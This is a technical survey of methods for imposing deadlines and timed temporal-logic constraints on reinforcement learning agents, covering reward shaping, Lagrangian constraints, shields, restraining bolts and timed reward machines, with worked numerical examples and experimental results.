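Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Most of the added terms cancel along a run, so their discounted sum over N steps is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is 0 in every state that ends the task, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is the same for every policy. For example, if γ = 1 and Φ is 0.3 at the midpoint and 0 elsewhere, the robot receives 0.3 on arriving at the midpoint and loses 0.3 on leaving.

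The condition on final states applies to failures as well as successes, so a robot that gets lost close to the goal must lose the credit it received for the distance covered. But when a run is cut off during training, the state keeps its usual potential, because the task has not ended and the estimated value of what follows already accounts for Φ.

Camacho and colleagues compute potentials automatically from the reward machine by treating it as a small decision problem in which the agent can pick any label it likes, solving it, and using the negative of each state's value as its potential. This gives no guidance for a step counter, because the counter tracks time and has no information about distance. From each of the states 4, 3, 2 and 1, the agent could pick "goal" next and earn 1, so all four have the same potential, −1. With γ = 0.9, the robot would receive 0.1 for every step before the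 end, whichever way it went.

A useful potential for a deadline has to combine the robot's position with the number of remaining steps, which is possible in the product because its states contain both. Let Φ be 1 if the task is still running and the map shows a path to the goal no longer than the remaining steps, and 0 otherwise. With a deadline of 4 and γ = 1, the depot has potential 1. The first corridor of the slow route is 4 steps from the goal with only 3 left, so its potential is 0 and the robot loses 1 on entering it. The robot is therefore penalized on its first move, whereas with the plain reward it would learn that the route is too slow only by never receiving a reward. The average return is now −1 for the slow route and −0.2 for the short one, each exactly 1 less than before.

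The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how fast the agent finds it. In the experiments of Camacho and colleagues, automatic shaping sped up learning in two grid worlds but gave no benefit in a third environment, where the agent used a neural network. Toro Icarte and colleagues also found that it helped in discrete environments but not in continuous ones. Other designers let the objective change. *DAPO* softens the hard length limit by adding a penalty that grows from 0 to 1 over the last stretch before it, so a correct answer that only just fits scores less than a shorter one.

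## Three ways to impose a deadline on an agent

In most examples so far, the robot earned reward only by meeting the deadline. Many agents also have something else to maximise, such as energy saved or area surveyed, and their designers must choose how to include the deadline formula φ in the problem. Let R be the total reward from everything except the deadline.

- As a reward, φ adds to what the agent earns. The agent maximises E[R] + w · Pr(π ⊨ φ), where w is the payment for satisfying φ.
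- As a constraint, φ limits the choice of policy. The agent maximises E[R] over the policies with Pr(π ⊨ φ) ≥ p.
- As a filter, φ limits the choice of action. With j steps left in state s, the agent may take action a only if Σ T(s, a, s′) · V_{j−1}(s′) ≥ p, and it maximises E[R] using the actions that remain. The sum is the best success probability still available after taking a.

Suppose the delivery robot must reach the goal within 5 steps with probability at least 0.9. It receives a reward of 1 for taking the short route, whether or not it arrives, and a reward of w for arriving on time. Its expected reward is w on the slow route and 1 + 0.8w on the short route, so the slow route, which meets the deadline requirement, has the higher expected reward only when w exceeds 5.

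| Use of the formula | Route | Success probability | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, w below 5 | short | 0.8 | 1 |
| Reward, w above 5 | slow | 1 | 0 |
| Constraint, p = 0.9 | each route half the time | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Filter, p = 0.9 | slow | 1 | 0 |

The constraint applies to the whole policy, so it allows a coin flip between the routes, which succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. The filter forbids the short route because its best success probability is 0.8. The constraint is right if the designer meant 0.9 as an average over many deliveries. The filter is right if every customer should have a 0.9 chance once the robot sets off, since the coin flip gives half of them only 0.8.

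### Restraining bolts

The person who sets a deadline may have had no part in designing the agent. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate module for this case, named after the device that limits what a droid can do in *Star Wars*. The bolt has its own sensors and a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), where φᵢ is a formula in LTLf or the richer LDLf and rᵢ is a reward. An automaton tracks each formula. At every step, the bolt sends the agent the automata's current states and adds rᵢ to the agent's reward if the automaton for φᵢ is in an accepting state.

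The agent never observes the facts the formulas refer to. In one experiment, a robot serving at a party knew where the guests, drinks and snacks were, but could not recognise anyone or remember who had received what. The bolt had the guests' identities and ages, and its formula required exactly one drink and one snack for each guest and no alcohol for minors. The robot learned a policy that complied after about a minute of simulation. For a deadline, a bolt would need only a sensor at the goal and a step counter, and it would pass the counter's state to the robot.

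The counter can also count events other than the agent's own steps. *Clock Specifications for Temporal Tasks in Planning and Learning* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi, 2023) adds a second formula, the clock, and the automaton for the task advances only when the clock formula holds. If the clock formula held once per corridor, a limit of three would mean three corridors instead of three time steps.

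The main theorem about bolts reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning on a model whose state combines the agent's observations with the automata's states. The proof leaves out of that model the facts that only the bolt can detect. This is valid only if those facts don't help predict what happens next, given the agent's observation and the automata's states. The condition fails, for example, if the bolt can detect a broken lift and the robot cannot.

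A bolt encourages compliance but doesn't guarantee it, because the agent can trade the bolt's reward for other rewards. If the bolt gives a reward of 4 for arriving by step 5, the slow route earns 4 and the short route earns 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, so the robot takes the short route. If the bolt's reward is 6, the slow route earns 6 and the short route earns 5.8, so the robot takes the slow route. The bolt's designer therefore has to know roughly how large the agent's other rewards are. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee compliance during or after training, partly because a designer may ask for something the agent cannot do. Their experiments provide little evidence of how often learning fails, since they chose each time limit so that a compliant policy always emerged.

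### Letting training set the price

With a constraint, the designer chooses p and doesn't have to guess w. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses this form for timed formulas, looking for the cheapest policy whose satisfaction probability exceeds a threshold over a finite horizon. A common way to solve such problems is Lagrangian relaxation, which puts a price λ ≥ 0 on falling short:

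L(π, λ) = E[R] + λ · (Pr(π ⊨ φ) − p)

The agent maximises L for the current λ. The algorithm then raises λ if the success probability is below p and lowers it if the probability is above p.

For the delivery robot, the best response again changes at λ = 5. Below 5, it is to always take the short route, which succeeds too rarely, so λ rises. Above 5, it is to always take the slow route, and λ falls. The coin flip is optimal only at exactly 5, where it ties with every other policy. If the robot switches fully to the better route after every update, it takes each route about half the time over a long training run, but its final policy may be to always take the short route, which breaks the constraint.

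Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, apply the method to signal temporal logic (STL), which sets time windows for conditions on measured quantities such as position. One neural network estimates the return from the ordinary reward and another estimates the return from the formula. The constraint sets a threshold on the second return. This return is a discounted sum of transformed scores, not a probability, so a designer who wants a 0.9 probability of satisfying the formula has to find a suitable threshold by experiment. Ikemoto and Ushio worry that an agent pursuing both aims from the start will see too few successful runs to learn from, so they train it on the formula alone first and add the ordinary reward later.

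*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a cost to each violation that an automaton detects. It proves that training approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where further updates change little, but a policy there may still violate the constraint. The formulas have no time limits, and a requirement to reach a goal keeps generating costs until the robot gets there. If this method were used for a deadline, it would penalise each step before arrival, with the drawbacks described earlier. Applying a single cost at the end of any run in which the robot missed the deadline would avoid those drawbacks.

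The experimental support is mixed. In a simulated world of coloured zones, plain PPO had a wall-collision rate of 3.7 percent, while the two versions with LTL costs had rates of 4.3 and 4.7 percent. Each was run with three random seeds. These rates don't measure compliance directly, because hitting a wall is not the same as violating the formula.

### Switching between two policies

Lin and colleagues meet the constraint by alternating between two policies. One aims only to satisfy the formula and never changes. The other learns to maximise R and ignores the formula. Before each episode, the agent picks the compliance policy with probability

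p_switch = min(1, p / p_low)

where p_low is a cautious estimate of how often the compliance policy succeeds. It is the lower end of a Wilson score interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate. After n episodes under that policy, with n_S successes and n_F failures,

p_low = [n_S + z²/2 − z · √(n_S · n_F / n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

and z = 2.58 gives 99 percent confidence. While p_low is below p, the agent always uses the compliance policy. In an episode that begins with the compliance policy, the agent is also free to pursue R once it has satisfied the formula.

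Every episode, including the first, is guaranteed to satisfy the formula with probability at least p. Episodes that begin with the compliance policy contribute at least (p / p_low) × p_low = p to this probability, even if no other episode satisfies the formula. This guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because p_low can occasionally overestimate the true rate.

If the compliance policy is the slow route, every trial succeeds and p_low = n / (n + z²), which passes 0.9 after 60 episodes. The robot then starts to take the short route occasionally, and in the long run it does so in 10 percent of episodes. It succeeds 98 percent of the time and earns 0.1 on average, where the coin flip would earn 0.5. The method earns less because its guarantee counts every reward-seeking episode as a failure, although the robot arrives in time in 80 percent of them.

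The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The compliance policy must succeed with probability at least p from every starting state. The agent must also know, for each action, which next states are possible and which have probability at least 1 − ε, for some chosen ε. The compliance policy takes the shortest route to success made up of these likely moves, which may not be the most reliable one. With ε = 0.2, the last move of the short route counts as likely, so the compliance policy takes that route and succeeds with probability 0.8, which violates the first assumption. With ε = 0.1, it takes the slow route.

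Before training, a designer can check the first assumption with a recursion like the one for V_k, using the worst permitted value for each unknown probability. Lin and colleagues also give a closed formula, which took less than a hundredth of the time in most of their tests but can be far more pessimistic. For one state, the formula gave a guaranteed success probability of 0.36, while the recursion gave 0.80.

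The experiments use a robot on an 8 × 8 grid whose moves go as intended 90 percent of the time. The robot had to visit a pickup point, one of two delivery points and then its base, stopping briefly at each, with 20 steps to reach each one. It also had to collect rewards elsewhere on the grid. The experiments compare the switching agent with the filter from *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which blocks actions using a lower bound on the chance of success in the remaining time. Over 1,000 episodes and 10 runs, the filter satisfied the task more often than required and collected less reward, while the switching agent's success rate stayed close to the target. Overstating the uncertainty ε made the filter block more actions but hardly affected the switching agent. Part of the switching agent's advantage comes from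 having less to learn, because its reward-seeking policy learns on the plain grid, while the filter's learner needs a separate entry for every number of remaining steps.

### Shields

A filter that operates during training as well as afterwards is usually called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) constructs shields automatically from temporal-logic formulas. Their main downside, according to the paper, is that they need an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Shields usually enforce safety, but they can also enforce a deadline, because arriving by step k means never entering a state from which the agent can no longer arrive in time.

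Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) construct shields from timed automata in *It's Time to Play Safe*. One version offers the agent a list of permitted actions, which may include waiting, and removes waiting from the list when any further delay would break the specification. The other lets the agent choose and replaces its action only if that action would break the specification or if time is about to run out. Both are designed as if the agent were an adversary that might do anything, so the specification holds in every run the model covers.

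Bloem and colleagues tested the second version on simulated platoons of cars that had to keep a safe distance. Ten-car platoons without a shield ran for an average of 544 of 2,000 time units before crashing, while shielded platoons never crashed. At every platoon size, agents that trained without a shield and were given one afterwards earned more reward than agents shielded throughout. Training without a shield means accepting crashes while the agent learns, and the researchers call for more experiments on the effect.

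Thresholds below 1 are harder to enforce one action at a time. Suppose the robot's first move succeeds with probability 0.9, and it can then take either a route that always succeeds or a higher-reward route that succeeds with probability 0.9. The first move and the higher-reward route each pass a filter set at 0.9, but together they succeed with probability only 0.81. The same filter can also be too strict. In the earlier example where loading uses up one of the 5 steps in half of all runs, the best policy succeeds with probability exactly 0.9, but the filter blocks both routes whenever loading is slow.

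*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves both problems by adding a risk budget to the state. The budget is the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. At each step, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its unavoidable risk. In the loading example, a starting budget of 0.1 allows a risk of 0.2 in half the runs and 0 in the others. It also allows the coin flip between the routes, which has the same average risk.

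Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under an exact shield of this kind is also the best under the constraint. They trained PPO agents with the shield on several tasks, including a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states and a streaming task where the agent could use its fast mode in at most 20 of 40 steps. The agents stayed within the permitted risk throughout training. Two standard constrained methods, PPO with a Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation, seemed to learn the constraint but failed to maximise reward in at least some of the tasks.

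That shield requires the transition probabilities that bear on safety. Several methods try to do without them:

- Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities as the agent explores and compute the shield from the estimates, which raises the question of how often to recompute it.
- *ProSh* (2025) learns a backup policy's risk with a neural network. Its guarantee is only as good as that network, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments.
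- Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, note that an earlier model-free shield looked only one or a few steps ahead. They train a network to estimate whether a whole multi-step course of action will end safely.

Looking far enough ahead is especially important when there is a deadline. If the agent has 4 steps, taking the slow route is a mistake from the first move, but nothing visibly goes wrong until time runs out.

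For robots that move continuously, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use a simpler quantity, the spare time:

spare time = time left − worst-case distance / (top speed − largest disturbance)

A robot is 6 metres from a stationary goal and has 5 seconds to reach it. Its top speed is 2 metres per second, but disturbances can slow it by up to 0.5 metres per second, so it may need 6/1.5 = 4 seconds, which leaves 1 second to spare. As the spare time runs out, the shield adds the smallest correction to the robot's chosen velocity that keeps the spare time from going negative. If the goal moves, the calculation uses a worst-case distance that allows for the farthest the goal could travel.

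In simulation, a robot that had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps did so in 99.56 percent of cases during training. On a harder task, with two randomly moving targets and a charger, its success rate was 95.2 percent. Most violations were slight delays.

### Compliance during training and the knowledge it takes

No method can promise compliance in the first episode without some prior knowledge, because the agent has not yet seen what its actions do.

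| Method | Compliance during training | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from a restraining bolt | no guarantee | rough size of the agent's other rewards |
| Constraint with a Lagrangian | no guarantee | no transition probabilities |
| Constraint with policy switching | probability at least p per episode, with high confidence | possible and likely next states |
| Timed shield | every run that fits the model | timed automaton of permitted behaviour |
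| Shield with a risk budget | probability at least p | transition probabilities relevant to safety |
| Spare-time correction | on time, or slightly late | speed limits and largest disturbance |

A Lagrangian method may be enough for a robot that learns in a simulator, where late deliveries harm no one, but a robot that learns while delivering to paying customers needs one of the last four methods.

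### Deadlines that cannot be met

With a deadline of 4 steps and p = 0.9, no policy complies, because the best success probability is 0.8. If the formula is used as a reward, the robot takes the short route and succeeds 80 percent of the time, with no sign that this falls short of what the designer wanted. With a Lagrangian, the success probability stays below p after every update, so λ keeps rising unless the designer has capped it. A λ that never settles can warn the designer that no policy complies, but it can also mean the agent is still learning. Policy switching keeps using the compliance policy, but its guarantee no longer holds.

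A filter at 0.9 blocks every action at the depot, so the designer must add a rule for that case. With a risk budget, the designer can see the problem before training starts, because the unavoidable risk of 0.2 exceeds the budget of 0.1 and no shield exists.

The designer can then relax either p or the deadline, and the choice changes the route. Lowering p to 0.8 allows only the short route. Extending the deadline to 5 steps makes the slow route certain to succeed. The relaxed time windows of Lin and colleagues don't help, because this task has no second part in which the agent could make up the delay.

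Yüksel and colleagues relax the deadline automatically. When the robot cannot move fast enough to keep the spare time from going negative, a slack variable lets it be late, with a large penalty in the calculation that chooses the correction. They prove that the delay is at most proportional to the slack. But the slack depends on how far the robot falls behind, so the theorem doesn't provide a latest arrival time in advance. In training, they start the robot only in places from which it can meet all its deadlines.

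### Satisfying the formula in unintended ways

As in the earlier coffee example, a robot can satisfy a rule about requests by hiding so that no one can make one. If the formula is a reward, the robot gets the full reward for hiding. If the formula is a constraint, the robot gets no reward for complying, but it still has reason to hide whenever hiding reduces R less than serving coffee does. A filter can force the robot to hide. If the robot can serve a request in time with probability at most 0.8, a filter with a threshold of 0.9 blocks any action that would let someone make a request but always allows hiding.

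Arriving at the last moment is another loophole. A robot that earns reward for every minute in the lobby and has a deadline for reaching the goal should stay in the lobby as long as it can. *ILCL* (2025), which trains agents under temporal-logic constraints with a Lagrangian method, mentions this behaviour and avoids it by giving high rewards only in the automaton's accepting states. Yüksel and colleagues want similar behaviour because each trip to the charger takes time away from learning. Their planner therefore favours schedules with fewer visits. Both kinds of robot satisfy their formulas, so a designer who objects to the delay has to shorten the deadline or reward early arrival.

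## Timed automata and timed reward machines

A step counter needs a state for every step before the deadline, so its size depends on the length of a step. A deadline of 14 minutes takes 16 states if a step lasts a minute and 842 if a step lasts a second. A timed automaton needs the same few states in both cases because it measures time with clocks, variables that increase as time passes.

### Clocks, guards and resets

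Xu and Topcu (2019), in *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, define a timed automaton by six components:

- a finite set of labels it can read
- a finite set of states
- a starting state
- a set of accepting states
- a finite set of clocks, which all start at 0
- a set of transitions, each with a source state, a label, a target state, a guard and a list of clocks to reset

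A guard compares clocks with whole numbers, as in y ≤ 14, and the automaton can take a transition only when its guard holds. A transition can also reset a clock to 0, so that the clock measures the time since that transition. What the automaton does next depends on both its state and the values of its clocks.

"Pick up the passenger within 14 minutes, then deliver" takes one clock, y, and four states: "waiting", "carrying", "delivered" and "failed".

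- From "waiting", a label containing "passenger" leads to "carrying" if y ≤ 14.
- From "waiting", any label leads to "failed" if y > 14.
- From "carrying", a label containing "destination" leads to "delivered", the accepting state.
- In every other case the state stays the same.

A deadline that starts at an event requires a clock reset at that event but no extra state. If the taxi must deliver the passenger within 10 minutes of pickup, the transition into "carrying" resets the clock y, and the transition into "delivered" has the guard y ≤ 10. Another transition goes from "carrying" to "failed" once y exceeds 10.

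Overlapping deadlines need more clocks. Suppose the taxi must also be back at its base within 30 minutes of the start. The automaton then needs a second clock, which it never resets, and one more state for the trip back. A step counter would need a separate state for each combination of the two times. With 14 possible pickup times and 10 possible values for the time since pickup, it would need 140 states just for the part of the trip with the passenger on board.

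A lower limit in the guard enforces a minimum wait. *Computational methods for stochastic control with metric interval temporal logic specifications* (Fu and Topcu, 2015) gives a one-clock automaton for F[3,5] R₁, where R₁ is a region the robot must reach. The automaton accepts a run that enters the region at time 3.5 and rejects one whose only visit is at 2.8 or at 6.

One clock is also enough for "answer every request within k minutes" if a single delivery answers all pending requests. The automaton resets the clock at a request only when no earlier request is pending, so the clock shows the age of the oldest pending request. If each request needs its own delivery, the automaton needs as many clocks as there can be requests pending at once.

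The clock shortens the description of the task, but the agent still has to know the clock's value to act well. When time takes whole-number values, combining "waiting" with each value of y reproduces the counter's states.

An agent that learns from an automaton also needs it to be deterministic, with at most one possible transition for each combination of state, label and clock values. Otherwise the automaton could be in several states at once, and the reward would be ambiguous. MITL formulas in general translate into nondeterministic timed automata, so Fu and Topcu restrict themselves to a fragment with deterministic translations. (*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses one-clock automata that can pursue several branches together.)

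### Timed reward machines

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines. Like an ordinary reward machine, a timed reward machine has a finite set of states, a starting state and terminal states. Each transition also has a guard and a list of clocks to reset. The machine gives a one-off reward for taking a transition and a reward, usually negative, for each unit of time spent waiting in a state. Both rewards can depend on the environment's state, so waiting in a busy corridor can carry a larger penalty than waiting at the depot.

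The first example uses Taxi, a standard test environment in which a cab on a small grid picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. In the machine, the constraint y ≤ 14 on one clock sets the pickup deadline, and a transition with the guard x > 1 on a second clock gives a higher reward for driving slowly.

To drive slowly, the agent must be able to wait, so each action becomes a pair (d, a), meaning "wait d units of time, then do a". The action a takes one unit, so all clocks advance by d + 1. The length of an action can be any constant, but it must be the same for every action. The machine can therefore time how long a robot waits for a lift door, but representing a lift that moves more slowly than the robot walks requires a semi-Markov decision process.

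With a deadline of 5 units, the delivery robot can wait up to 3 units on the short route but can't wait at all on the slow one. If the desk opens at time 3 and arriving earlier counts as a failure, the robot must wait a total of 1 to 3 units on the short route to succeed. An agent without delay actions would arrive by that route at time 2 and fail.

The return discounts by elapsed time instead of by the number of decisions. Let tᵢ be the time at which the agent makes decision i, counting from 0:

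tᵢ = (d₀ + 1) + (d₁ + 1) + … + (dᵢ₋₁ + 1)

G = Σ γ^tᵢ · (rᵢ + wᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the lump sum and wᵢ is the reward for waiting. If waiting earns c per unit of time, then

wᵢ = c · (1 − γ^dᵢ) / (1 − γ), with whole-number clocks

wᵢ = c · (1 − γ^dᵢ) / (−ln γ), with continuous clocks

The first line sums the discounted reward over the units of waiting, and the second integrates it over the whole wait.

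Roy and colleagues work through two trajectories in a small environment. The agent starts in s₀ and must reach s₁ and later s₃, passing through s₂. Reaching s₁ earns 5 and reaching s₃ earns 10. Waiting costs 2 per unit in s₀, 1 in s₁ and 4 in s₂. The two trajectories use the same moves and both last 6 units, but they wait in different places. With γ = 0.9 and whole-number clocks:

| Decision | First trajectory | Contribution | Second trajectory | Contribution |
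|---|---|---|---|---|
| In s₀ | wait 2, then move | 5 − 2(1 + γ) = 1.20 | wait 2, then move | 5 − 2(1 + γ) = 1.20 |
| In s₁ | wait 1, then move | −γ³ ≈ −0.73 | move at once | 0 |
| In s₂ | move at once | 10γ⁵ ≈ 5.90 | wait 1, then move | γ⁴(10 − 4) ≈ 3.94 |
| Return | | about 6.4 | | about 5.1 |

The first trajectory is better because it waits where waiting is cheap. Continuous clocks preserve the ranking, with returns of about 6.61 and 5.46.

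In the table, both trajectories reach s₃ at time 6, but the reward of 10 has weight γ⁵ in one and γ⁴ in the other. This is because the definition discounts the lump sum only up to the moment of the decision, before the wait begins. A robot at the midpoint of the short route can therefore wait three units before its last move without reducing the discounted value of the delivery. If it waits those three units at the depot instead, the delivery's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. A designer who wants to discourage waiting before the last move has to add a guard or a penalty for waiting.

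### Learning with clock values in the state

The product state is a triple (s, u, v) of the environment's state, the machine's state and the clock values. Let M be the largest number that appears in any guard. Once a clock passes M, its exact value no longer affects any guard, so the product records it as ∞. With whole-number time, each clock then has M + 2 possible values.

Delays also need a limit, which Roy and colleagues set at M. They prove that shortening longer delays to M cannot lower a run's return if waiting always earns negative reward and the return from every decision onwards is positive.

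Q-learning works on the product almost as usual. After the agent waits d units, takes action a and lands in (s′, u′, v′), it moves its estimate of Q((s, u, v), (d, a)) towards

R + γ^(d+1) · max over (d′, a′) of Q((s′, u′, v′), (d′, a′))

where R is the lump sum plus the reward for waiting. The exponent d + 1 is the only change to the formula, and it makes a long wait discount the future more than a short one. The estimates converge to those of an optimal policy under the standard conditions: the agent keeps trying every action in every product state, and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed.

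Delay actions make the table much larger. The earlier building example, with 1,000 positions, 4 actions and a deadline of 100 steps, needed 400,000 numbers. With one clock that has 102 possible values and delays from 0 to 100, the agent needs about 41 million for each non-terminal state of the machine. In their experiments, Roy and colleagues cap delays at the largest number in any guard that sets a minimum or exact time, since waiting longer only reduces the reward.

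They also extend the counterfactual experiences of Toro Icarte and colleagues. After one real move, the agent also updates its estimates for other clock values and delays. Since trying every combination would take too long, it considers only clock values near the real one, usually within 5 units, and only delays that satisfy a guard.

### Whole-number and continuous clocks

Continuous clocks can allow policies that whole-number clocks rule out. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, the agent makes two moves. If it waits for some time strictly between 0 and 1 before the first move, it earns 5 for that move and 7 for the second, minus 1 per unit of waiting. If it doesn't wait, the reward for the first move is −10. If it waits a full unit, the reward for the second move is −10.

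With whole-number clocks, no policy has a positive return. With γ = 0.9, not waiting gives −10 + 0.9 × 7 = −3.7, and waiting one unit gives 5 − 1 − 0.81 × 10 = −4.1. With continuous clocks, a short wait earns both rewards:

| Wait before the first move | Return |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3.7 |
| 0.5 | 10.49 |
| 0.2 | 10.97 |
| 0.1 | 11.13 |
| 0.01 | 11.28 |
| 1 | −4.1 |

The return approaches 5 + 0.9 × 7 = 11.3 as the wait shrinks but never reaches that value, because a wait of exactly 0 violates the guard. No optimal policy therefore exists, so Roy and colleagues look for a policy whose return is within a chosen ε of the limit.

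The example depends on a strict guard, which excludes its boundary, whereas ordinary deadlines such as y ≤ 14 include theirs. *Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Duration Calculus for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Dole, Gupta et al., 2021) uses the established result that, when the guards include their boundaries and the agent maximises the probability of reaching a target, whole-number delays achieve the optimum even though time is continuous. Strict guards require a slightly larger model, which treats the two ends of each open interval separately.

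So a designer who wants the taxi to collect its passenger within 14 minutes can restrict its waits to whole minutes without losing anything, as long as the agent controls the timing and the numbers in its model are whole. The result doesn't cover moves that take a random amount of time. If a lift ride takes 37.4 seconds on one trip and 41.9 on the next, rounding the times can make a late arrival count as on time.

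### Finer steps, regions and corner points

A tabular learner can't store values for infinitely many clock readings. The simplest remedy is uniform discretisation, which divides each time unit into κ equal steps and then applies the whole-number method. In the example above, κ = 2 allows a return of 10.49 and κ = 5 allows 10.97. With several clocks, the table grows quickly as κ increases. Each clock has M · κ + 1 values, excluding ∞, so two clocks with M = 15 have 256 combinations for κ = 1 and 5,776 for κ = 5. The number of possible delays also grows.

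Regions remove the need to choose a step size. A region is a set of clock values that no guard can distinguish, now or after any further wait. With one clock and M = 2, the regions are the points 0, 1 and 2, the open intervals between them, and everything above 2. With two clocks, a region also fixes which clock has the larger fractional part, because that clock will reach its next whole number first. For example, if x = 1.2 and y = 0.5, y will reach 1 before x reaches 2.

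The return depends on how long the agent has waited, which a region doesn't determine. The corner-point abstraction therefore pairs each region with one of its corners, the whole-number points on its boundary. For example, the region containing x = 1.2 and y = 0.5 is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Pairing a region with a corner means that the clock values are inside the region but extremely close to that corner.

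The agent now chooses both a whole-number delay and which region around the resulting corner to enter. In the two-move example, it can choose a delay of 0 and the region just after 0. The abstraction assigns this choice a value of 11.3, the unattainable limit. In continuous time, the policy waits for a tiny interval and earns slightly less.

Roy and colleagues prove that Q-learning on this abstraction finds a policy within any chosen ε of the best continuous-time return if the number of decisions in a run is bounded and the discount factor is close enough to 1. How close it must be depends on ε and the length of the run.

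The second condition comes from the proof, which replaces the discount curve γ^t with the straight line 1 − λt, where λ = −ln γ. A linear function on a region is greatest at a corner, so policies that stay near corners are good enough whenever the line is a good approximation. For a lump sum of 1 at time T, the error is at most (λT)²/2. With γ = 0.999 and T = 100, this bound is 0.005. With γ = 0.9 and T = 10, it is 0.56, which is too large to be of much use. Penalties for waiting add a separate error. Corner points may still work well for such a γ, as they do in the two-move example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

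### Taxi and Frozen Lake experiments

Roy and colleagues tested the method on Taxi, which has 500 states, and on Frozen Lake, a slippery grid of 64 states with ten holes and three goals, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8. A typical timed reward machine for Taxi required the cab to collect the passenger, visit a green location and then drop the passenger off, all under timing constraints. In Frozen Lake, the agent had to reach the three goals in order and move slowly. Training took up to 300,000 steps with γ = 0.999, and the results are averages over 10 runs.

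| Task | Clocks | Product states | States explored | Learning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, first machine | whole-number | 51,000 | 1,050 | 184 |
| Taxi, first machine | continuous | 1,402,500 | 3,148 | 356 |
| Taxi, second machine | whole-number | 127,500 | 910 | 50 |
| Taxi, second machine | continuous | 23,358,000 | 2,990 | 84 |
| Frozen Lake, first machine | whole-number | 13,056 | 1,693 | 40 |
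| Frozen Lake, first machine | continuous | 2,242,368 | 5,763 | 85 |
| Frozen Lake, second machine | whole-number | 768 | 174 | 35 |
| Frozen Lake, second machine | continuous | 2,880 | 247 | 45 |

For the second Taxi machine, corner points make the product 183 times larger, but the agent visited only about three times as many states and took 68 percent longer to learn. Roy and colleagues explain the gap by noting that no policy can reach most of the product's states.

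The larger totals also seem to be loose upper bounds. The figure of 23,358,000 equals 500 × 4 × 229 × 51, which suggests that the count pairs each of 229 regions with all 51 combinations of clock values. A region of two clocks has at most three corners, so pairing each region only with its own corners would give a total under 1.4 million. The other continuous-clock figures fit the same pattern. The numbers of explored states are therefore a better guide to the difficulty of these tasks than the product sizes.

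Updating estimates for alternative clock values and delays noticeably raised returns with both kinds of clock and helped agents finish their tasks sooner. Corner points often gave higher returns than whole-number clocks when the task needed substantial delays, most clearly in a Frozen Lake task designed to require precise timing. An ordinary reward machine did worse than the timed methods, but its agent had no delay actions, so it could not satisfy guards that require waiting. This comparison therefore shows that the tasks need waiting but provides little evidence of how well the timed agents learn.

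### Accept-or-reject monitors and graded rewards

The same paper compares two ways of rewarding a timed task. A taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 units of time, visit the green location within the next 15 and reach the destination within another 15. One version, a monitor, gave a reward of 1 for completing all three parts and 0 otherwise. The other used the same states, clocks and guards but also rewarded each part. The agent did not reliably learn the whole task with the monitor, but when each part was rewarded, it learned to satisfy one guard after another and eventually completed the task.

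Both versions have clocks, so the result is evidence for intermediate rewards, not for timed automata. The graded version can change the best policy, as it did when the delivery robot received a bonus at the midpoint, even though it keeps the same guards and Roy and colleagues describe it as leaving the specification unchanged. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy if the potential takes the clock values into account.

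### Automata from timed formulas

A designer can also write a formula and compile it into a timed automaton. Xu and Topcu infer the formula from the agent's own experience. In their main test, a robot on a 9 × 9 grid had to find a green region, stay there for at least 5 units of time and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 units. The robot did not know where the regions were. It received a reward of 100 for success and −10 for failure.

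Of the first 10,000 episodes, 19 succeeded. The algorithm used these and 200 failures to infer an MITL formula that located the green region exactly and the yellow one approximately. It compiled the formula into an automaton with two clocks, one running from the start and one measuring the stay in the green region. Q-learning then used the robot's position, the automaton's state and the clock values together. An inaccurate formula could make the agent track its progress through the task incorrectly, but it could not change what counted as success, because the reward still came from the environment.

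| What the learner used | Episodes needed to find the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Its last five positions | 834,590 |
| The inferred automaton | 13,850 |
| The inferred automaton and values learned on a similar task | 2,220 |

In the last row, learning starts from an earlier task with a 4-unit stay and different regions. The algorithm matches the clocks and states of the two tasks' automata and copies the learned values to the new task. The counts evidently exclude the 10,000 episodes of data collection, since the last count is below 10,000. They also exclude the training on the earlier task, so much of the advantage of copying would disappear if that task had no other use.

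Learning depended heavily on the quality of the formula. With a vaguer formula that also fitted the data, the agent had not found the optimal policy after 2 million episodes. In a second test, where the robot had to return to a blue region every 10 units of time, the agent reached its first high score after 610 episodes with value copying and 1,540 without it, but both versions took about 6,000 episodes to converge.

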